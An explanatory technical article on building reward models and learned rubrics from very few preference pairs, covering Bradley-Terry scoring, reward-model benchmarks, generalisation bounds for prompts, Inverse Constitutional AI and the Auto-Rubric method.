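# Reward modelling from very few preference pairs and learned rubrics

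## Background: reward models, preference pairs, rubrics and the benchmarks

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's responses. Developers use it in place of human judgement because people cannot grade all the responses that a language model writes during training. In the standard use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models after training, in best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N responses to one prompt and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

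Reward models and learned rubrics are built from preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses and a label marking the preferred one. The label can come from a person, an automatic check such as a unit test, or another language model. The strongest trained reward models learn from millions of pairs, while data-light methods use a few dozen to a few thousand. Some data-light methods turn the pairs into a short written rubric that a language model applies, and others fit a small number of weights on top of a frozen model. Both rely heavily on a language model that could already judge answers to some degree, so the hard part of assessing these methods is measuring how much the few pairs added.

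### Fitting a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model is a network that outputs one number, r, for each response. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual construction: developers copy a language model and replace the final layers, which would predict the next word, with a linear layer that has a single output. The labels are comparisons, though, and the output is a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items from paired comparisons, connects the two:

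P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged, and a score of 4.5 means nothing by itself.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an existing reward model, to score three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. Answer 1 correctly describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition and scores 4.48. Answer 2 changes only "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and scores 4.47. Answer 3 repeats the error, adds a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scores 4.66.

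With these scores, the formula gives answer 1 a probability of σ(0.01) = 0.502 of being preferred to answer 2, which is almost even, and σ(−0.18) = 0.455 of being preferred to answer 3, which is the wrong order. If a developer trains on the pair "answer 1 preferred to answer 3", the loss starts at −log 0.455 = 0.79 and falls to 0.13 when the score gap rises to +2. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals one minus the predicted probability, so it drops from 0.55 to 0.12, and pairs that the model already gets right have little further effect.

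The label on that pair doesn't include a reason for the preference. It fits "prefer correct physics" and "prefer the shorter answer" equally well, and only other pairs in which the correct answer is longer can distinguish the two. This is one reason scalar models need so much data.

### Generative reward models and prompted judges

A generative reward model is a language model trained to write out reasoning or a critique before it gives a verdict. RM-R1, for example, is trained with distillation and reinforcement learning to set out criteria and reason through them. R3 scores a response against whatever rubric the user supplies and explains the score.

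A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to compare or score responses, usually without changing its weights. A judge given no rubric and no example comparisons is a zero-shot judge. It is the most important baseline for methods that use little preference data, because it shows what the language model can do without any preference pairs. The literature uses these terms loosely, and *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), for example, counts prompted judges as generative reward models.

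Judges can be inconsistent in two ways that scalar models are not. Their verdict can change when the two responses swap places in the prompt, and it can change from one run to the next because language models sample their output at random. Voting@k addresses the second problem by running the judge k times and taking the majority verdict. If a judge were right 70% of the time on an item, independently on each run, voting@5 would be right about 84% of the time. If it were right only 40% of the time, voting@5 would lower its accuracy to about 32%. Voting therefore helps only on items where the judge is right more than half the time, and real gains are smaller than those calculated here because repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

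In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) used voting@10 on one benchmark, voting@5 on two and a single run on a fourth. They found that most of the benefit came from the first five votes. For each vote, the model writes out its reasoning in full, whereas a scalar model reads each response once and gives the same score every time.

### What a rubric is

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit, separately checkable criteria for assessing model outputs. Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the assessment. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions of quality, while an atomic rubric uses only yes-or-no checks.

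A short example, condensed from a longer rubric that Xie and colleagues learned from preference pairs:

1. Key facts, definitions and attributions are correct.
2. The response meets every explicit constraint in the prompt.
3. Each phrase adds information, without filler.

To apply the rubric, Xie and colleagues give the judge one prompt containing the criteria, the user's question and all the candidate responses, and instruct it to rank the responses without ties and explain the ranking. If the user in the cat example had asked for one sentence, only answer 1 would meet the first criterion, while answers 1 and 3 would both meet the second. Answer 3 would do worse on the third because of its closing phrase. The judge would therefore rank answer 1 first, reversing the scalar model's ranking.

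The criteria agree in this example. When they conflict, the judge has to settle the trade-off itself because the prompt gives no weights. The rubric also doesn't explain the physics, so a judge that cannot distinguish superposition from entanglement will pass both answers on the first line, and that line won't help it choose between them.

Rubrics differ in where they come from:

- A learned rubric derives from preference pairs, and its makers check it against their labels.
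- A self-generated rubric is one that the judge writes from the prompt alone.
- A human-written rubric is the work of annotators, for one specific prompt; RubricBench, a later test set, relies on these.
- A rubric generator is a model trained to write a new rubric for every prompt.

Training a scalar reward model adjusts network weights, whereas learning a rubric changes text. Text has no gradient to follow, so the method has to propose wordings and test them.

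### Heavy training: Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is an example of reward modelling with large amounts of data. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after two stages of curation.

The first stage used both people and language models, and produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. A language model annotated each pair with information including the qualities a user would want and a labelling guideline specific to that pair. Human annotators then verified a portion of the pairs under a protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and to run code. The annotators made the final decisions. Their labels formed the "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set.

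In each round, the team trained a Bradley-Terry model on the silver pairs, tested it on the gold ones, and used the results to decide what to label next. For each gold pair the model got wrong, they took up to eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. For each pair it got right with probability p, they took 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is one new pair when p is 0.9. Several language models then labelled these new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

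The second stage was fully automated. The team kept a pair unchanged if the best model's prediction so far matched its existing label, and otherwise used language models to judge it. As a further filter, they checked pairs against a separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

Liu and colleagues trained eight scalar models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the resulting data using only the Bradley-Terry loss. They also trained one of the eight, an experimental release, on discarded pairs with their labels flipped.

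In their ablations, a model trained with another 12 million uncurated pairs did no better than one trained on only the small starting set. But about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to pass the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, and human curation added 2.3. The size of the training set, 26 million pairs, is therefore a poor guide to the minimum number of comparisons a good scalar model needs.

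A good part of the final score also depends on the base model, even with 26 million preference pairs. Training on the same pairs gave an average over seven benchmarks of 85.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 79.3 for Qwen3-8B, which are about the same size.

### Why anyone wants to use fewer pairs

Learning a rubric from a few preference pairs is cheaper than training a scalar reward model on a large dataset. Careful labels need people with search engines and time, and Xie and colleagues say Skywork-Reward-V2 used 64 H800 GPUs, whereas they learned their own rubric from 70 pairs. Rubrics are also readable, so anyone can strike out a bad line and run the judge again, while a developer who dislikes what a scalar model rewards can only collect more data and retrain. Needing few pairs makes adaptation faster, which matters for a hospital, a law firm or a single user with particular tastes, who might well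 have fifty comparisons but will never have a million. However, a judge that writes out its reasoning several times per verdict is far more expensive to run than a small scalar model.

### Five benchmarks

Accuracy on a benchmark is the share of items on which a method picks the response labelled best. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected response. Disagreement among annotators limited accuracy on older test sets to 60 to 70%, so the RewardBench pairs mostly have a verifiable reason for the label, such as a bug or a wrong fact. The hardest section, Chat Hard, draws largely on pairs designed to fool language-model judges with polished answers to a slightly different question. Liu and colleagues at Skywork later found that gains on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably carry over to other benchmarks,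 and that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by placing one correct response among four, mostly for new prompts from real users. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The six subsets are Focus (495 prompts), Factuality (475), Safety (450), Math (183), Precise Instruction Following (160) and Ties (102). Precise Instruction Following has constraints like "Answer without the letter u", which only one of the four responses meets. Ties instead has questions with several right answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. Its score combines whether every right answer beats every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers. Across 113 reward models, the overall score correlated at 0.87 with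 performance in best-of-N sampling, but it predicted the outcome of RLHF training much less well.

RM-Bench tests whether style misleads reward models. Both responses to a prompt usually come from GPT-4o, and the rejected one contains a subtle error. Each response has a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The "hard" score is accuracy on the three comparisons in which the rejected response is longer or more heavily formatted. The reward model with the highest overall average in 2024 scored 46.6% on these, below the 50% expected from guessing.

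RMB covers 49 scenarios of helpfulness and harmlessness. It contains preference pairs and best-of-N lists, and a method gets credit for a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser. GPT-4 produced the labels by grading each response on a five-point scale. In a sample of 200, human annotators agreed with those labels on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs, so a very high score on RMB partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

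*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a correct and an incorrect answer from GPT-4o's repeated attempts at the same question. The questions are difficult, have known answers, and cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Style offers no clue, so the judge more or less has to solve the problem. GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge, close to the 54.6% it scored when solving the same problems. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong, so a judge that guesses at random each time scores 25% and one that always picks the first response scores zero. A scalar model scores each response separately, so order doesn't affect it and guessing earns it 50%.

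| Benchmark | Items | Chance level | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs in four sections, plus about 17,200 from older test sets | 50% | Weighted mean of sections, older sets at half weight |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four responses | 25% | Unweighted mean of six subsets |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | 50% | Unweighted mean of four domains |
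| RMB | Over 18,000 pairs, plus best-of-N lists | 50% on pairs; one third or less on lists | Unweighted mean of four subset scores |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs, in both orders for judges | 50% for scalar models, 25% for a coin-flipping judge | Share of all pairs correct |

Some papers don't use the scoring rule in the last column, and this can change a score by more than the gaps under discussion. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 78.2 on RewardBench 2 by the official rule. Weighting every prompt equally would raise the score to about 84.3, because the model's three weakest subsets are also the three smallest.

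Xie and colleagues weight every prompt equally. Their published category scores for a Qwen3-32B judge with a learned rubric give their overall figure of 82.27 only if weighted this way; the unweighted mean of the categories is 79.4. Their Ties score also matches 84 correct out of 102, without the official margin component. On RM-Bench, they report 88.11 for the same judge, but the mean of the four domains would be roughly 84 to 85. For JudgeBench, the original paper by Tan and colleagues pools all the pairs, while the Skywork tables average the four categories, so GPT-4o scores 56.6 in the former and 59.8 in the latter from identical category scores.

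*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) departs further from the standard set-up. It drops the Ties subset, sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other subsets to develop its method, and reports the mean of three runs on the remaining prompts.

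## Theory: how much a few dozen preference labels can teach

Xie and colleagues' 70 preference pairs provide only 70 labels, and basic statistics limits how much any method can learn from so few. A learned rubric may still be good, but most of its content must come from somewhere other than the labels.

### Seventy labels carry at most 70 bits

A preference label has two possible values, so each comparison provides at most one bit of information, as Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) point out in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. A label provides a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If a judge already predicted each label with 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time, each label would add 0.72 bits on average, and 70 labels would add about 50 bits.

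Seventy bits can specify only about four arbitrary tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write, because picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. The rubric that Xie and colleagues learned has five sections, and the first is nearly 90 words long, so the whole rubric probably has at least 500 tokens. The labels therefore can't have determined its wording. At most, they helped to choose among texts that a language model was already likely to write.

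Seventy labels also give only a rough measure of accuracy. If a rubric picks the preferred response on 80% of all pairs, its score on a random sample of 70 has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 70), or 4.8 points. This makes it hard to tell an 80% rubric from an 85% one. Suppose the two rubrics disagree on 15% of all pairs, with the better one right on 10% of all pairs and the worse one right on 5%. On a sample of 70, they would disagree about ten times, and the worse rubric would score at least as well as the better one about one time in six. Detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 460 pairs.

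### Choosing the best of many candidates

The highest score among many candidates also tends to overstate that candidate's accuracy, because the score is partly luck. If 1,000 rubrics each have a true accuracy of 80% and make mistakes independently, the top scorer will typically get about 66 of the 70 pairs right, a measured accuracy of 94%.

A standard result bounds this error for any source of pairs. For one rubric chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the score on n random pairs exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). With |H| candidates, the probability that at least one score is that inflated is at most |H| times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable risk of being wrong, and solving for ε gives

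gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The gap is how much the score on the n pairs can overstate accuracy on new pairs from the same source. For n = 70, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 candidates, the numerator is 6.9 + 3.0, and the gap is √(9.9/140) = 0.27, or 27 percentage points. A rubric that scored 90% on the 70 pairs would be guaranteed only 63% accuracy on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Candidates | Gap with 70 pairs | Pairs needed for a 5-point gap |
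|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points | 600 |
| 10 | 19 points | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 27 points | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 35 points | 3,400 |
| Any text of 500 tokens | 622 points | 1.1 million |

The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand to a million adds 8 points. But H has to include every rubric the method could have produced, not just those it tried. When a language model writes rubrics after reading the labelled pairs, H is enormous, even if the model writes only sixty.

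### An arbitrary page of text

The last row of the table uses a formula from *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). There are |V|^L texts of L tokens over a vocabulary of size |V|, so ln|H| becomes L × ln|V|. For 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, ln|H| is about 5,400, and the bound on the gap with 70 pairs is 622 points. Accuracy can't be off by more than 100 points, so this bound rules nothing out, and statisticians call it vacuous. With the same 70 pairs, the bound already reaches 50 points for a text of three tokens.

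A cleverer proof can't remove the problem for all models at once. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar upper bound and a nearly matching lower bound. Together, the bounds mean that, up to constants and small terms, the examples must outnumber the tokens in the prompt for performance to carry over to new data for every possible model and data source. With 70 examples, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a 10% tolerance, the lower bound gives a prompt length of 28 tokens. At that length, for some model and data source, at least 90% of the time some prompt's success rate on the sample differs from its overall success rate by at least 90 points.

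Yu and colleagues prove this by constructing a transformer in which each prompt gives the right answers for one particular sample and for nothing else. No one would expect a rubric about factual accuracy to work that way in a real judge, so the theorem shows that a guarantee for rubrics has to assume something about the judge or about which texts are plausible. The bound from Akinwande and colleagues is three years older than the generalisation result from Yu and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first for prompting, as far as they know.

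### Using a language model as a prior

Most strings of 500 tokens are gibberish, and no method would ever propose them. The bound can take account of this by giving each text h a prior probability P(h), fixed before anyone looks at the labels, and allotting it a share δ × P(h) of the total risk. The same derivation then gives

gap ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A text with a prior probability of one in 1,000 gets the same bound as a text chosen from 1,000 equally likely candidates. PAC-Bayes theory extends this bound to learners that pick a text at random from a distribution Q. It replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the KL divergence between Q and the prior P, which measures how much Q differs from P.

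Akinwande and colleagues took P from a language model, LLaMA-7B, and tested the idea on image classification. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, classified each image by comparing it with one short prompt per class. On ImageNet, handcrafted prompts had a test error of 25.6%, and the bound on their error was 31.9%. In an experiment on a smaller image set, a greedy search built prompts one token at a time, using training images with some labels randomly flipped. Training and test accuracy fell together, so the search apparently couldn't find prompts that memorised the noise.

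The bounds were much weaker with few examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the search used 20 images per class and found prompts with a test error of 13.8%. The bound was 167.5% without the language-model prior and 63.4% with it. A linear classifier fitted to CLIP's features from the same 200 images had a bound of 259.1%, yet its test error was 3.8%. A method can therefore do well on new data even when its bound is vacuous, but this type of argument can't then explain why it succeeds.

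Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, made the prior more informative by telling the language model what the task was. They used 150 to 300 examples to optimise a yes-or-no prompt for detecting hate speech. With no task description, the best error bound was 88%, worse than a coin flip's 50%. With a two-sentence description, the search selected "Is this hate speech?", which had a bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. A search for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt with a bound of 163% and a test error of 14.1%, although the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap.

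By these figures, a full rubric is far from having a guarantee. With 70 pairs, a bound below 50 points requires ln(1/P(h)) to be under 32. The four words "Is this hate speech?" had a value of 17.4, even after the model had read the description. For a 500-token rubric to stay under 32, the language model would have to give each token a probability of about 94% on average.

Counting exact wordings is too strict because many rubrics lead a judge to the same verdicts. The bound also works if P(h) is the combined probability of all the rubrics that lead to the same verdicts. The more often the model writes such a rubric without seeing any pairs, the smaller the gap. With 70 labels, the gap would be 27 points again if one in every 1,000 of the rubrics it writes this way led to those verdicts, and 19 points if one in ten did.

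The guarantee also assumes that the judge never saw the preference pairs during its own training. Akinwande and colleagues make the same assumption about CLIP and say that they can't verify it. It is just as hard to verify for a language model trained on much of the public internet, where the common preference datasets are available.

These limits don't make the benchmark scores unreliable. An 82% score on RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the benchmark can show that a finished rubric is good even if the 70 pairs were too few to show it.

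### Fitting weights to frozen features

Methods that fit weights have a corresponding theory, in which the number of weights replaces the length of the text. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear: r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers that a frozen model computes for prompt x and response y, usually from its last internal layer, and θ holds the d weights to learn. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the standard fit has an error of at most

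C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true score gaps on the n pairs, and the factor C grows quickly with the largest score the model allows. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, proportional to √(d/n), on the reward lost by choosing responses with the learned model. This bound applies only once n exceeds some multiple of d.

Some data-light methods fit about 20 weights, whereas the last layer of a typical 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 features. With the same number of pairs, √(d/n) is 14 times larger for 4,096 features than for 20, so it would take about 14,000 pairs to match what 70 pairs achieve with 20 weights. With only 70 pairs, the data give no information about at least 4,026 of the 4,096 directions in weight space, and some choice of weights will almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. With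 20 weights, fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible labellings can be fitted perfectly, so a perfect fit is evidence of a real pattern.

Far fewer labels are needed if only a few features matter. Yao and colleagues show that if k of the d weights are non-zero, the best achievable squared error is proportional to k × ln(d/k)/n, rather than d/n. For k = 5 and d = 4,096, k × ln(d/k) is about 34, so finding and weighing the five relevant features is roughly as hard as fitting 34 weights. The estimator that attains this rate must search every subset of features, which is impractical, but a standard penalty on the size of the weights comes close under further conditions on the data.

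On a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 features, the penalty raised accuracy on human-labelled pairs by at least 3% compared with an unpenalised fit. But the fit kept about 4.5% of the features with 800 pairs and 7.5% with 3,200, or roughly 90 and 150 features rather than a handful. The number rises partly because the penalty shrinks as pairs are added. One human criterion may also be spread over many of the model's features.

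A model that reads the pairs in its prompt and fits no weights faces a different limit. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a one-layer transformer can keep giving the wrong probabilities for a new person's choices however many labelled pairs it reads. The error arises because the model averages the pairs and then applies a fixed linear map, which can't undo the nonlinear relation between weights and choices. The paper attributes the error to binary labels, which omit the strength of each preference, and shows that adding the person's response times removes it. The labels can't be the whole problem, because the fit that Zhu and colleagues analyse converges on the right weights from the same kind of labels. The theorem doesn't cover full-sized judges, which have many nonlinear layers.

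### Two explanations for success with few pairs

Xie and colleagues attribute their result to the "low intrinsic dimensionality" of human preference criteria. On this view, people judge answers by a few recurring standards, such as accuracy, compliance with instructions and clarity, and 70 pairs are enough to reveal them all. The sparse-weights theorem is the mathematical version of this claim. Their main evidence is that new rubrics soon stopped adding variety, as measured by the coding rate, and this triggered the early stopping rule. However, a language model wrote those rubrics, and they would also become repetitive if the model tended to reuse the same standards whatever pairs it saw.

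The rival explanation is that the judge already learned the preferences in its own training, and the pairs only bring them out. Qwen3 and similar models have been through preference training. The theory is compatible with this explanation but can't be used to test it. Akinwande and colleagues say that their bounds depend on the pretrained model already containing a good solution, and that their analysis can't address why it does.

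The explanations make different predictions about self-generated rubrics, which are written without any pairs. If the labels show which criteria matter, a self-generated rubric should do clearly worse than a learned one. If training has already given the judge the preferences, a self-generated rubric or a sensible generic prompt should achieve most of the gain, and shuffling the labels before learning should do little harm. The explanations also differ on unusual preferences, such as a law firm wanting every answer to begin with the weakest point in the client's case. Seventy pairs should be enough to teach this if learning is easy simply because the rubric has few criteria, but not if pairs can only bring out preferences the judge acquired in training.

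Both explanations predict stable results across different samples of pairs, and Xie and colleagues found this when they repeated the procedure five times with different pairs, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. The average score on RewardBench 2 was 82.15, with a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 75.62 for the zero-shot judge. The scores should have varied more if the procedure had used 70 noisy labels to choose among rubrics of very different quality. It is more likely that most of the rubrics it could have produced work about equally well.

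A comparison of two judges with about 8 billion parameters each gives some support to the second explanation. The same learned rubric raised Qwen3-8B from 74.37 to 80.91 on RewardBench 2, but Llama-3.1-8B only from 43.80 to 45.36. The choice of judge affected the score far more than the rubric did. On the original RewardBench, however, Llama gained more than Qwen, 3.6 points against 0.6, though Qwen started at about 93%. A judge also needs both to identify what people prefer and to check whether an answer has it, and the comparison doesn't separate these abilities. For example, Llama may favour accuracy as people do but fail to detect errors.

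After Skywork's training on 26 million pairs, the Llama version outscored the Qwen version, so Llama's low score as a judge doesn't show that it is a poor basis for reward modelling. The training either taught Llama something it lacked or drew out knowledge it already had that a rubric in the prompt could not.

The prompts and responses also contain information that neither the labels nor the judge's training supplies. Seventy pairs include 70 prompts and 140 responses, often hundreds of words each. Without any labels, a language model can learn from this text what users ask for and how the answers tend to differ, for example in length, tone or factual detail. This narrows the set of plausible criteria, although only the labels can show that these particular users prefer, say, shorter answers. A learned rubric can therefore beat a self-generated one because of the text alone. Measuring what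 the labels add requires a third rubric, which the same model writes from the same pairs with the labels hidden or shuffled.

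## A rubric learned from 70 preference pairs, step by step

Xie and colleagues used Auto-Rubric to turn 70 preference pairs into a rubric. In both Auto-Rubric and a close predecessor, Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model proposes reasons for individual labels and an algorithm chooses which reasons to keep. They differ mainly in how the algorithm chooses. Inverse Constitutional AI counts how many labels each reason predicts across the whole training set, while Auto-Rubric checks each reason only on the pair it came from and then selects a varied set.

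### The predecessor: Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a language model judge responses against a written list of principles, the constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from the judgements and looking for the principles. They wanted the list of at most n principles that maximises the share of pairs on which a judge following the list picks the labelled winner. Their algorithm has five steps:

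1. A language model reads one pair with its label and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. It does this under two prompts, one of which asks for rules that pick out bad responses, because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds of rule.
2. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that rules with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups the near-duplicates.
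3. The algorithm keeps one random rule from each cluster.
4. A language model applies every remaining rule to every training pair and votes for one response, for the other, or for "not relevant".
5. The algorithm drops rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that do more harm than good. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n, usually five.

The main experiment used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each labelled by four people. In each of six repetitions, Findeis and colleagues drew 65 training pairs for writing the constitution and another 65 pairs for testing it. They ran the experiment twice, once with the majority labels and once with those labels reversed. They compared the results with those of PairRM, a small trained reward model, both as released and after fine-tuning on the training pairs.

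| Agreement with test labels (%) | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no constitution | 72.6 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o, learned constitution | 68.5 | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no constitution | 64.9 | 35.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, learned constitution | 67.4 | 39.5 |
| PairRM, as released | 64.6 | 35.4 |
| PairRM, fine-tuned | 69.2 | 38.5 |

These judges are long out of date, so the pattern of results matters more than the exact percentages. On ordinary preferences, the constitution lowered GPT-4o's score by four points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judge relied too much on the five short rules and too little on its own, more nuanced model of what people like. On reversed preferences, the constitution raised GPT-4o's score from 27% to 66%, while fine-tuning PairRM on the same pairs barely helped.

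So the labels can override what a judge learned in training, but reversing a judge takes very little information. Flipping every verdict of the GPT-4o judge without a constitution gives 72.3% agreement with the reversed labels, which is higher than the agreement with the constitution. The constitutions contained rules such as choosing the response with "incorrect or nonsensical logic", and a few of these may be enough to make a judge prefer the worse answer. Findeis and colleagues suspect that such rules bring out an "opposite persona".

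A smaller experiment tested arbitrary tastes, which a judge is unlikely to have learned in training. Findeis and colleagues made 30 pairs from three invented preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with 38% of the labels on its own and with 87% when given a constitution. They tested on the same 30 pairs that produced the constitution, so the result shows that short rules can describe an odd preference, but it doesn't show how well the rules carry over to new pairs.

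The same limit applies to their constitutions for two individual users, one with twelve labelled pairs and one with nine. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 83% to 93% for the first user and from 89% to 94% for the second. These gains amount to about one more correct verdict for the first and, on average, half a verdict for the second.

Checking rules against the labels was essential. When Findeis and colleagues replaced steps 4 and 5 with a random choice of rules, agreement fell from 66.4% to 40.8% on the reversed AlpacaEval labels and from 86.7% to 51.7% on the invented preferences. Removing duplicate rules mattered less. Without that step, agreement on the reversed labels rose to 70.0%, perhaps because a judge is more likely to follow a repeated rule when it conflicts with the judge's usual preferences, while agreement on the invented preferences fell to 80.0%. More data didn't help. With 324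 training pairs, agreement on the reversed labels was 61.5%, although the test pairs were also different.

A rule can predict the labels without being the reason for them. The best of the six constitutions for the original AlpacaEval labels begins with a rule to choose the response that includes redundant information, and three of the six contained rules favouring wordy or repetitive answers. Probably no annotator wanted redundancy. Longer answers may have been better for other reasons, or length may have swayed the annotators without their noticing. Findeis and colleagues add that different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well, so we can't assume that any of them describes the annotators' actual reasoning.

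### Writing and checking criteria for one pair

Xie and colleagues at Alibaba and Ant Group released Auto-Rubric in October 2025 and later revised and retitled the paper. Their main source of pairs was a training set of 4,626 from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human comparisons. Qwen3-32B wrote the criteria.

For each pair, the writer receives the prompt, both responses and the label, and proposes criteria that would favour the labelled winner. A judge then compares the two responses using those criteria, without access to the label. If the judge picks the winner, the criteria pass. If not, the writer gets the failed criteria back and tries again, for up to ten rounds. In the revised version, it also gets feedback on what went wrong.

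The documentation for OpenJudge, a software library that includes the method, has a pair that illustrates the loop. A user wants a function that merges two sorted lists. One solution joins the lists and sorts the result in a single line. The other steps through both lists together, which takes more code but less work when the lists are long. The longer solution is the labelled winner. If the writer first proposed "prefer concise code that uses built-in functions", the judge would pick the one-line solution and the criterion would fail. The writer might then propose "prefer the solution that needs fewer steps on long inputs", and the judge would pick the labelled winner.

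The rejected criterion would have passed on two other pairs in the same documentation, whose labels favour built-in functions or standard library tools. The check only tests whether a criterion leads to the right verdict on its own pair, so failing it doesn't make a criterion bad. Inverse Constitutional AI would have tried both criteria on all the pairs and counted the results.

Auto-Rubric can also learn from more than the labels. In the 2025 version, the writer's prompt includes comments by human experts and an instruction to summarise them as criteria. The software tutorial from ModelScope (2025), the Alibaba platform that hosts the code, uses a data format with an optional field for each annotator's written reasons. A comment such as "the second answer invents a survey link" gives the writer an almost complete criterion. With such comments, the 70-bit limit applies only to the labels,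 and "70 preference pairs" understates the human input.

Most pairs passed verification at the first attempt. On HelpSteer3, the judge picked the labelled winner 86.1% of the time with the first criteria, 92.7% after two revisions and 95.8% by the last round. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, the figures were 93.9%, 97.4% and 99.2%. Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's labels follow more consistent patterns than those of human annotators.

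These percentages measure fit to labels that the writer had already seen. Each pair also has its own criteria, so the writer can succeed by describing the winning answer. Repeated attempts also raise the percentages. A judge that flipped a coin would pass half the pairs in the first round and 99.9% within ten. The HelpSteer3 result is better read as showing that about 4% of the labels conflicted so strongly with the judge's own preferences that it rejected them ten times, even with criteria written to justify them.

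The next stages use only criteria that have passed, so the method tends to lose the labels that the judge is least likely to agree with. Some of these labels are mistakes, but others may reflect preferences that differ from the judge's. Losing them probably helps a general-purpose rubric, but it could remove the pairs that matter most for a user with unusual tastes.

### Keeping a varied set

The criteria that pass go into a pool, ten pairs at a time. Many repeat each other, since dozens of pairs can turn on accuracy or on following instructions. Auto-Rubric converts each criterion into an embedding and searches for a subset R with a high coding rate, a measure of how many different directions a set of vectors covers:

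coding rate = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

E is a matrix with one criterion's embedding per column, so EᵀE contains the similarity between every two criteria. I is the identity matrix, |R| is the number of criteria in the subset, and ε sets how small a difference between criteria counts. The search is greedy, so at each step it adds the criterion that raises the score most and never removes one it has already added.

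Adding an unrelated criterion raises the score more than adding a paraphrase of an existing one. For example, with embeddings of length 1, ε = 0.5 and natural logarithms, a single criterion has EᵀE = 1 and ε²|R| = 0.25, so the score is ½ ln(1 + 4) = 0.805. Adding a second criterion raises ε²|R| to 0.5. If the two are unrelated, with a similarity of zero, each contributes a factor of 1 + 2 = 3 to the determinant, and the score is ½ ln 9 = 1.099. If the second is a close paraphrase of the first, with a similarity of 0.8, the score is only 0.931.

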